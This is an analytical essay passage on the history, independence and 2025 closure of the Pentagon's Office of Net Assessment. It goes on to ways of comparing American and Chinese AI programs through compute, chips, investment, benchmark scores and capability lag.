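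The main finding was that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. The interviewees described a 1968 Defense Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. A general recalled a 1972 exercise in which officials told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million people. When they asked him to push a button, he trembled and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

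Nearly all the interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. One reason was that American missile silos looked poorly protected and stood close together. This suggested to Soviet officers that the missiles were meant to be launched before an attack could reach them.

American analysts also underestimated some dangers. American officials had come to think that the Soviets were unlikely to pre-empt, meaning to attack because the enemy seemed about to. According to the interviewees, Soviet leaders kept that option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. An American president who put forces on alert as a warning could therefore have provoked the attack he was trying to prevent. The interviews also confirmed Team B's claim that the Soviets had wanted nuclear superiority, but not its claim that they believed they could win a nuclear war.

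The interviewees thought that the arms industry, more than the General Staff, had determined how many weapons the Soviet Union built. Factories delivered more than the services had requested, and officials resisted cuts to avoid putting people out of work. American analysts had taken the resulting surplus as a sign of aggressive plans. The interviewees' account resembles Marshall's own theory of Soviet forces, but in a September 1995 memo he was not persuaded by what the study said about the industry's role in setting force levels.

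In the early 1980s, Hines recalled, many American officials believed that the Soviets would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To correct them, he emphasized how well the Soviets had prepared for a conventional war, but he later found people citing his work as proof that the Soviets planned to start one. He thought that poor analysis had done little harm under 1970s defense secretaries such as Schlesinger and Brown, because they used the basic data and ignored the accompanying conclusions. He considered some of their successors in the 1980s less skeptical. If he was right, the judgment of individual secretaries did more than any office to restrain exaggerated estimates.

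### Checking the recollections

Interviews are fallible evidence because, as Hines warned, people forget, defend themselves and stay loyal to their old organizations. Generals had a motive to blame the arms industry for an expensive buildup that had helped no one. When Dmitri Ustinov, who had run that industry, became defense minister in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev thought the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy". Kataev came from the industry's side. He and another interviewee, Viktor Surikov, helped Hines arrange several interviews and decide how much weight to give each person, so the 21 witnesses were less independent of one another than they might appear.

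Hines tried to check their accounts in the Soviet archives, but found papers from after 1963 almost impossible to see. Researchers have since obtained some of this material. "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't" (2008), by Pavel Podvig, draws on notes that Kataev kept while working for the Party. The notes indicated that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than American intelligence had believed, and that the Soviet Union could not realistically destroy American missiles in their silos. This supports the interviewees on an important point. The notes are better evidence than Kataev's memory, but they still come from one of the study's main witnesses.

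The interviewees disagreed about "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. Danilevich said the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version and abandoned it as too dangerous. Others said they had deployed an automatic trigger, to be switched on in a crisis. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which also drew on Kataev's papers, describes a system that entered service in 1985 and left the final decision to officers in a bunker. This fits Danilevich's version better.

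Documents from the Soviet Union's allies are harder to interpret. In the early 1990s some analysts concluded from East German exercise papers that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use nuclear weapons first. The BDM study argued in response that these analysts had confused a first strike with pre-emption. *A Cardboard Castle?* (2005), a collection of Warsaw Pact documents edited by Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne, shows how offensive some of the planning was. A 1964 Czechoslovak plan called for troops to advance into France within days, amid many nuclear strikes. But the plan assumed that NATO had attacked first, so it cannot show whether Soviet leaders would have waited for a NATO attack.

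The evidence from other sources is strongest for Soviet fear of an American attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the panel that had once pushed for Team B, reviewed secret evidence on the tense autumn of 1983. It concluded that some Soviet leaders had probably feared a surprise attack, and that American intelligence had been too quick to dismiss the signs as propaganda. The government declassified the review in 2015.

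### Did the method feed the rivalry?

The most direct evidence that the competitive strategies program imposed costs on the Soviet Union is the Soviet reaction to it. Andre counted scores of hostile articles in Soviet newspapers and journals between the fall of 1987 and the winter of 1988, and took them as proof that Moscow was alarmed. Some of the alarm may have been real, but the Soviet government, which controlled the press, also had reason to turn Western opinion against the program. The articles do not show that the Soviet Union spent more because of the program. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops.

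The interviews show how the method could have caused harm. If Soviet officers already expected an American first strike, a strategy designed to make them doubt their own forces would have looked like further evidence that one was planned. Kataev said that, by Soviet estimates, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of American nuclear weapons by the early 1980s. Hines concluded that such shifts pushed both countries to keep upgrading their forces.

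But he also found that, mostly for internal reasons, Soviet nuclear forces had responded relatively little to American actions. If so, Marshall's strategy deserves little blame for feeding the nuclear buildup and little credit for draining the Soviet economy through it. Air defense may have been an exception, because it had its own service with a reason to answer each new bomber.

Hines thought American misjudgments about Soviet intentions were more dangerous in a crisis. They had little effect on how many weapons the Soviet Union built, but they could have misled a president who had only hours to decide what a Soviet alert meant.

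## Independence, secrecy and the closing of the office in 2025

Marshall's office accepted BDM's study of Soviet intentions even though he found part of it unconvincing, which suggests that the office's contractors had some freedom to disagree with him. But the study was not public for 14 years, so few people could use it to correct anything.

### The direct line to the secretary

According to Desch's review in The National Interest, Marshall insisted from the beginning on reporting directly to the secretary of defense. An analyst who reports to the under secretary for policy has to get an unwelcome paper past the official whose policy it questions. Even without suppressing the paper, that official can ask for another draft or send it to the secretary with a cover note that plays down its conclusions.

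Several secretaries loosened the arrangement or tried to. In 1985 the office reported to Fred Iklé, the under secretary for policy. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen planned to move it to the National Defense University, but gave up after Marshall's admirers protested. When the Pentagon considered closing the office in 2013, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel that abolishing it would be "a serious error", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open* reported. Hagel kept the office but decided that December to have it report to the under secretary for policy.

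A month later three senators introduced a bill to reverse that decision. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014) would have written the office's direct reporting line to the secretary into law and barred the secretary from delegating it. The head of the office could have given the secretary his views without anyone else's approval. The bill would also have given the office its own line in the budget, making it harder for a hostile official to cut its funding unnoticed. The defense bill of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) and the defense act that the U.S. Congress passed that December each had a section on the office.

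Reporting directly to the secretary protects an office from everyone else in the Pentagon, but the secretary still appoints its head, decides whether to read its work and can lose interest in it. Marshall therefore had to make himself useful to each new secretary, and he served under 12 of them, from both parties.

Marshall's long tenure helped protect the office's independence. He was 93 when he retired and had no higher post to seek, so he could spend years on a question that no secretary had asked. He had also trained two generations of analysts, who jokingly called themselves alumni of "St. Andrew's Prep" and defended the office while working at universities and think tanks. However, his interests shaped the office's choice of subjects for 41 years, and Desch thinks he stayed too long. The office's protection also depended partly on Marshall himself. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer,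 took over in May 2015, and the office lasted only ten years after Marshall's retirement.

### Contractors and secrecy

Because its staff was so small, the office relied on contractors, some of which depended on it for funding. Desch wrote in 2014 that CSBA, the think tank where Marshall's biographers Krepinevich and Watts worked, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from ONA, or 40 percent of CSBA's budget.

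A contractor in that position can be biased without falsifying anything. A study usually leads to another if it finds a new danger, but tends to end the work if it finds none. The contractor also knows which dangers interest the client.

BDM, the one contractor whose work is well documented, shows no consistent bias, since its findings on Europe in the 1970s were alarming and its 1995 study was mostly reassuring. But by 1995 the Soviet Union had been gone for more than three years, so a reassuring finding about it threatened nobody's budget. A harder test would be how often, if ever, contractors told the office that a current rival was weaker than officials believed, but outsiders can't run that test without the studies.

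The office's contracts became a political issue because of Stefan Halper, an American foreign policy scholar at Cambridge. He received about $1 million for several ONA studies, and had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the matter in 2019. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2020), he said that the Pentagon's inspector general had found problems with Halper's contracts and similar problems with others. He added that some people Halper had cited as sources reportedly denied contributing. Baker, whose office had bought the studies, repeatedly told Grassley that Halper's work was "high quality" and met the terms of the contracts.

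Secrecy made outside checks even rarer. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser quotes Eliot Cohen as writing in 2019 that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers. There are good reasons for this secrecy. A military service may be more willing to hand over evidence of its weaknesses if Congress and the newspapers won't see it, and a defense secretary may take bad news better in private.

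But an assessment with two readers cannot restrain the estimates that everyone else uses. Secrecy may also make the public more likely to hear alarming conclusions than reassuring ones, because officials who want more money have a reason to leak the alarming ones and nobody gains much by leaking the others. Team B's findings reached the press within weeks, while the office's assessments of the same nuclear balance stayed secret for decades.

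Desch's figure of about 25 net assessments, one of them declassified, appears to be the latest public count, and it may have changed very little since 2014. In *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley (2022) reported the director's 2018 statement that the office had not produced a net assessment since 2007.

### The military-technical revolution

Krepinevich, then an Army officer on Marshall's staff, wrote the declassified assessment, a 1992 report on what Soviet writers had called a military-technical revolution. In the early 1980s Soviet officers had begun to argue that accurate conventional missiles, linked to sensors that could find targets far behind the front, might soon replace nuclear weapons for some missions. Krepinevich argued that, besides new technology, such a revolution required armed forces to find new ways of fighting and reorganize to use them, as Germany had done with tanks,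 aircraft and radios between the world wars.

The report was unwelcome in 1992. The American services had just won the Gulf War and could easily have concluded that they needed only better versions of what they had. Marshall and his staff thought the war had shown an early stage of the change, and that other countries would eventually acquire precise missiles too. Large bases and ships near an enemy's coast would then become easier targets.

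Much of this has held up. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the Gulf War, and about two-thirds of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Precise missiles and cheap drones have since spread to countries much poorer than the United States.

The case that Marshall exaggerated the Soviet threat starts with how he read the evidence. Desch quotes him describing a well-financed and increasingly effective Soviet effort to catch up in every kind of military technology. Yet the Soviet officers were writing largely about weapons that the United States was developing, and they worried that their own electronics industry could not match them. An analyst could have read the same articles as evidence of an American advantage. That reading would have been more "net", and it fits the weapons' later history better.

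Marshall also had trouble saying how large the revolution was. In 1999, after almost 20 years of work on the subject, he conceded that analysts still had no framework or adequate models for judging the effects of information warfare. Desch argues that Marshall's faith in the revolution encouraged Donald Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech war, which is hard to separate from the failed occupation of Iraq. That link is loose, because better weapons did help a small force defeat Iraq's army quickly, and the occupation failed for reasons that the 1992 report was not about. Marshall's biographers also say he had doubts about the plans for the war. But a secretary can go wrong by taking only the part of an idea he likes, and an office that avoids recommendations leaves him free to do so.

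### China

The office's defenders rely most on its early attention to China. A CNAS essay credits it with anticipating the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge by several decades. In the 1990s, Pentagon planners were mainly preparing for regional wars against countries such as Iraq and North Korea. Marshall, meanwhile, was paying for translations of Chinese military writings and for war games in which China used missiles to keep American forces out of the western Pacific. China later built such missiles in large numbers.

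Desch accepts that China's rise is the main strategic challenge for the United States, but gives Marshall less credit for seeing it because plenty of other strategists reached the same conclusion without his assessments. Desch also thinks China's forces reflect the usual methods of a weaker power facing a stronger one more than the mature revolution Marshall had described. He blames Marshall's preoccupation with China and new technology for a failure to take terrorism seriously before September 2001. This last charge is somewhat unfair to an office whose job was to look decades ahead, though it does show that a small staff concentrating on one rival can neglect other threats.

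*Asia 2025*, a study the office sponsored in 1999, gives a better reason to suspect exaggeration. It concluded that a strong, stable China would keep challenging the existing order in East Asia, and warned that a weak, unstable China could also be dangerous because its leaders might turn to military adventures to stay in power. Each claim is plausible, but together they make China a threat whether it succeeds or fails, so hardly any news from China could have lowered the estimate. Where the participants lacked knowledge, they assumed a dangerous enemy, much as the analysts Marshall criticized in 1973 had done.

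The forecast that China would become a powerful military rival was right. It is still unclear what China will do with that power, which matters more in judging whether the office inflated the threat.

Warnings about China also became a weaker test of the office's independence as they became less inconvenient to the military. In 1999 such a warning conflicted with the department's plans. By 2010 the Navy and the Air Force were developing AirSea Battle, a concept for defeating coastal missile defenses like those China was building. CSBA published its own version that year, which included strikes on missiles and sensors inside China. Critics warned that such strikes could lead to nuclear war. The concept also gave both services arguments for new ships, bombers and missiles, so a warning about China now suited two of the three military departments. CSBA's version went well beyond diagnosis, which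 showed that the office's rule against recommendations did not bind the people it paid.

### Grassley's charges

Grassley criticized the office's later years, especially how little it produced. Grassley (2020) put its average budget from 2007 to 2019 at roughly $17 million a year, with a low of about $9 million in 2014. At that average, the office spent about $190 million in the 11 years after 2007, a period in which it may have completed no net assessments.

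In his 2020 speech Grassley said that the office had performed no annual net assessments since 2007, but elsewhere he left out the word "annual". He has also said that the law requires one every year, probably referring to a provision under which the secretary of defense had to send Congress a yearly comparison of American and allied forces with those of potential enemies. The office's own assessments could each take several years, and it continued to produce other studies. The office may therefore have neglected a yearly report without giving up comparison altogether.

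But a second piece of evidence supports Grassley. On 14 April 2020, after he had begun his inquiry, the Pentagon issued a new version of the office's directive. Grassley said the new version dropped the word "shall" from the passage that had required the office to produce net assessments, and described the office's research in more general terms. He called this a cover-up. The Pentagon may instead have been trying to make the directive match what the office already did, but that would still support his main point, that the office had not been producing the net assessments required of it.

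In June 2020 Grassley introduced a bill to reform the office by requiring it to complete a net assessment and the inspector general to review its contracts. In January 2025 he instead recommended that Pete Hegseth, then Trump's nominee for secretary of defense, close the office, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In a February letter, Grassley (2025) asked Hegseth for every net assessment since 2007 and complained that the office improperly classified work that taxpayers had paid for. If he was right, some of the secrecy protected the office rather than national security.

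### The order of 13 March 2025

Hegseth signed the order on 13 March, three weeks after the deadline in Grassley's letter. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that the order called for civilian staff to move to other jobs in the department, officers to return to their services, and contracting officials to end all the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

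Grassley celebrated the end of an office he considered wasteful and a saving of more than $20 million a year. The order to plan a new office made both the closure and the saving less certain. It also suggests that waste was not the only reason for the closure, since a secretary who objected only to bad contracts could have canceled them and kept the staff.

Krepinevich urged the Pentagon to reconsider in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, which CNAS carried. He knows the office's work better than almost anyone, but he once worked there and later ran a think tank that depended on its money. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. That is possible, though the office is better known for warning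 about China than for easing fears of it.

The office's defenders mostly pointed to insights from the 1970s to the 1990s, while Grassley pointed to a lack of output after 2007. The office could have deserved its reputation under Marshall and still have been doing poor work by 2025. The defenders' best answer to Grassley would have been a list of what the office had completed since 2007, but secrecy made that difficult to provide, even if the office had completed a lot.

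The office's present status is unclear. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and it reportedly has a smaller budget. Yet the Department of Defense's list of key officials, current as of August 2026, still puts the director of net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". It states that Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's position by administrative action, and it lists no director after Baker.

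Both accounts could be true. The list is openly incomplete and covers mainly senior posts, so it might omit a smaller office under a lower-ranking official. A commercial catalogue still marks the Department of Defense's April 2020 directive on the office as active, but that is weak evidence, because a directive can remain active after the people it governs have left. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an order that settles the matter. If an office does exist, the most important unknown is whom its head reports to.

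### Britain's office

Britain opened a similar office in its Ministry of Defence in 2022, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. The name ties the office to the minister, as Marshall's direct line tied ONA to the secretary. "Challenge" means testing the ministry's own plans and assumptions, for example with war games and red teams. Its staff are therefore expected to check their colleagues' work, which ONA's directive never clearly required.

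Its first director, the Oxford historian Rob Johnson, left in 2024 after about two years. That July, after he had left the job, he told the Financial Times that Britain was not prepared to fight and win a war of any scale, and that its forces would quickly run out of ammunition in a large operation. An estimate of Russia alone would have missed those weaknesses.

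## What can be measured in a rival's AI program

The Pentagon closed the Office of Net Assessment while American officials were trying to judge a new competition, with China in artificial intelligence (AI). Estimates of that competition can conflict even for a single product. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a model that writes text and computer code. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that K3 had beaten the best publicly available American models in a coding test. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described hacking tests by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which K3 did much worse than the newest American models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives K3's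 overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

Both results can be accurate, since building a web page and breaking into a computer are different skills. An analyst who quotes only one result will mislead readers about the other skill.

### Compute

Compute, the chips and processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of a program to observe from outside. Much of it is in large data centers, which analysts can study in satellite photographs because they need so much cooling equipment.

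Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a research group's public directory of data centers, follows one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, from the day workers began clearing the land in October 2023. AI chips give off a great deal of heat, so the analysts look for cooling towers, and they leave out one zone of the site that has too few. They treat a building as running once it is structurally complete and its cooling fans leave colored streaks in the images, a sign that the blades are turning. They combine this with company statements and what they know about Huawei's chips. They estimate that Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts and have the capacity of 81,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.)

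The estimate depends heavily on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent. Horinger has the equivalent of 64,000 H100s if only 60 percent of the racks hold chips, and 107,000 if all of them do.

Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says it has roughly seven times as much.

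These comparisons can overstate or understate China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed overstates how well Chinese chips perform because, according to Epoch AI, their software is unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. But satellite analysts undercount China's compute if they miss a site or if Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

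Counts of data centers are cruder and less reliable. According to MeriTalk, Stanford University's AI Index counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That would mean China has fewer than 543, but Hanso (2025) reports that it had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, not including smaller ones. The two counts clearly use different definitions. Both also count a modest server hall and a site like Horinger as one data center each, much as Western officials once counted an empty Soviet division and a full one as one division each.

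### Chips

Analysts can also estimate how many chips each country's companies make. Epoch AI does this for Huawei by starting from high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and China has trouble producing. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly 3 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, for about 100 times the output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home that year, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

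CFR, an American think tank, similarly calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. CFR uses the figure to argue for keeping American export controls, but Epoch AI's separate calculation makes the figure hard to dismiss as advocacy.

The ratio is 200 to 1 in production but only seven or nine to 1 in compute because production is what Nvidia and Huawei make in a year, while compute includes everything each country has accumulated. China has bought or smuggled many Nvidia chips and has other chipmakers besides Huawei, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. The production ratio is therefore useful for judging how China would manage without foreign chips, but it greatly exaggerates China's present shortage.

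Companies' own claims are harder to use. A Chinese company has reason to exaggerate how well it does without Nvidia's chips and to hide any training on smuggled ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

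### Money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the Chinese figure as $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1.

This comparison almost certainly understates the Chinese effort. Much of China's money comes through state guidance funds, which invest public money in favored industries, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* warns that they complicate the comparison. Adding public money would change the American total much less, since the U.S. government awarded only about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. If Chinese state funds matched private investment, the ratio would fall to about 11.5 to 1, and if they were four times as large, it would fall below 5 to 1. These multiples are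 invented, but they show how much the ratio depends on whether state money is counted.

Private investment totals also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has cost $6.4 billion, more than half of China's private total for 2025, and Huawei can pay for it without outside investors. American technology companies spend even more of their own revenue, so including this spending could raise or lower the ratio between the two countries' totals. A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries, a problem that also arose when the CIA priced Soviet conscripts at American wages.

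### Model performance

The AI Index reported that by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

A percentage difference between such ratings means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Suppose one model is rated 1,500 and another 1,460, a gap of 2.7 percent. Under the usual chess formula, the first would win about 56 percent of votes between them. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the first model would win exactly as often, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. Voters may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and most of their questions are probably too easy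 to separate the best models.

Other indexes give somewhat different gaps. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses a more informative method. It treats models like students taking an exam, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

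In April 2026 CAISI (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, at 800. A lead of 460 points means about 14 times the odds. How large that looks depends on the difficulty of the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving a task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The gap almost disappears on easy tests because both models score near the maximum. CAISI's actual scores follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and DeepSeek 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent.

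Unpublished tests matter because models' training data may include published questions and their answers. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with American models released about two months before it. CAISI included unpublished tests in its evaluation and committed to its list of tests beforehand. It found V4 Pro level with an American model released about eight months before it.

CAISI's results can still be wrong. When it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it found that mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10 percent without instructions that Z.ai had recommended. Testers who don't know about such instructions will underrate a Chinese model. CAISI is also part of a government that wants good news. When CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek were published, NIST, the agency that houses it, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That pressure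 would tend to make CAISI underestimate the rival.

### Capability lag

A capability lag is the time one side's models take to reach a level of performance that the other side's have already reached. To calculate it, an analyst takes a new Chinese model's score on a test, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between their release dates. The results for three recent Chinese models vary with the test.

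CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with American ones overall and on hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. Moonshot released another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. A reply to Abu Baker (2026) on the forum LessWrong, in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, assessed it using Epoch AI's index of general capability, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) used a different index.

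| Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Epoch AI's index | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index in EconoTimes | 3 |

Informed opinion covers a similar range. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Wang estimated six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine. The lowest figure, a couple of weeks, is from Flanders-China's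 *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* and reflects the excitement over K3. For late 2026, three to nine months is a fair range, with six months near the middle.

Epoch AI's index showed that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of that index was American, whereas the AI Index, which used Arena votes, found that the United States and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Arena voters evidently favor different qualities from those Epoch AI's tests measure.

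The lag between AI models tends to look shorter on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the open-weight lag to estimate China's, but that estimate would leave out a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed.

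The measured lag also depends on the timing of releases. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model every four months, and each one is six months behind on the day it appears. The lag will grow to almost ten months just before the next release, so a journalist writing on release day and an analyst writing almost four months later could report different lags and both be right.

Forecasts of how far Chinese models lag American ones have a short and mixed record. Before K3, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). That forecast was about half a year too late on general rankings, but government tests a week later suggested that the analysts' caution was reasonable on hacking. K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The American models achieved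 the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 software flaws, and K3 achieved it on none.

### Adoption by firms and armed forces

A country gains little from a good model that nobody uses, but use is difficult to measure. One indicator is downloads. CAISI found that in the month after its release, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads as gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. But one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and an automated system may download it repeatedly. Download counts also exclude closed models, which account for most American use.

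Robot counts, by contrast, favor China. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW, and The Next Web puts its rate at nine times the American one. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed motion and use little AI, so these figures measure factory automation better than they measure AI, and they probably exaggerate China's lead in using it. Surveys could in principle cover both countries in the same way. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) reports on one that favored China in physical applications. But managers may say that they "use AI" whether they have rebuilt a production line or bought a few chatbot subscriptions, and those who want to look modern will say yes.

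Military use of AI is even harder to measure. Outsiders can read purchase notices, budget requests and military journals, and can watch parades. From these they can learn what officers want to buy and what they want others to see, but much less about whether a unit's software works, whether soldiers trust it, or whether it would survive jamming. A count of purchases could overstate military use, or far understate it if some programs are secret. Any percentage given for either side's military adoption would deserve little confidence.

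### How a small gap and a large one can both be real

Chinese companies have come close to American scores with much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The American model Grok 4 scored 147 and took about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 120 times as many. (Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and the margins of error around the two scores overlap.)

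Efficient training explains part of this. Bloomberg Intelligence says American laboratories use plentiful chips to push performance as high as possible, while Chinese laboratories accept slightly lower performance to use much less computing power. Each further improvement near the top may also require far more computing power than the last, in which case a large compute advantage yields only a few extra points.

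Copying is another explanation. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves them some of the work of discovering how to produce such answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models with research. A six-month lag combines the two, so it cannot show how far behind Chinese laboratories would be on their own. The share that comes from distillation is difficult to measure because outsiders rarely see the training data.

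Rented chips make the gap in compute look wider without affecting the gap in performance. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips in another Asian country, an analyst counting data centers in China will miss those chips, but the model will still appear in the rankings. Tests on which models already score near the maximum hide part of any remaining difference in performance.

### Counting data centers and counting missiles

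Satellites can photograph large data centers, as they did Soviet missile launchers. The buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are all visible. Construction takes so long that in November 2026 Epoch AI could forecast a February 2028 opening for a building already under construction at Horinger.

A missile silo has only one use, but a data center can recommend videos, train a model or analyze radar images for an army, and it looks the same from above in each case. A photograph also doesn't show who is using the chips. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would make companies check who their customers are. A government could also spread chips across ordinary data centers or put them underground. A very large secret site is unlikely because of the electricity it would need, but a secret site of a few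 thousand chips is entirely possible and might be enough to run a finished model for military use.

Analysts of AI have a great advantage over their Cold War predecessors because they can test some of a rival's systems directly. Americans could not test a Soviet missile to measure its accuracy, and the intelligence agencies overestimated it for years. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. Chinese analysts cannot do this with the best American models because the developers keep them closed, but they can pay to use the public versions.

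Neither side can test what the other has not released. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that the rankings that placed K3 third excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which was not public. CAISI had access to a version of Mythos and reported in July that it scored 57 percent on the test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Chinese laboratories may also be holding back models, which American testers could not include. An analyst who counts Mythos but assumes that China has released everything is judging the two sides by different standards and will probably underestimate China. Comparing only public models is fairer, though it leaves out the strongest systems on at least one side.

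## A net assessment of the American and Chinese AI programs

A six-month capability lag is hard to interpret until an analyst says what the leading country could do in that time. Cyberattack and defense make a good first case, because the same AI model can find software flaws for people who want to repair them or people who want to break in.

### Cyberattack against defense

Suppose that American defenders get a model that can find a certain kind of flaw 7 months before Chinese attackers get an equally good one. The defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs (called patches) and install them on every machine. If this takes 3 months, they finish 4 months before the attackers can start. If it takes 12 months, the attackers have 5 months in which some machines are still open to them. The numbers are invented, although British testers did measure a lag of just under 7 months on long simulated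 attacks. In general,

exposure = patching time − capability lag

with a minimum of zero.

| Capability lag | Exposure if patching takes 3 months | Exposure if patching takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 2 months |
| 7 months | 0 | 5 months |
| 4 months | 0 | 8 months |
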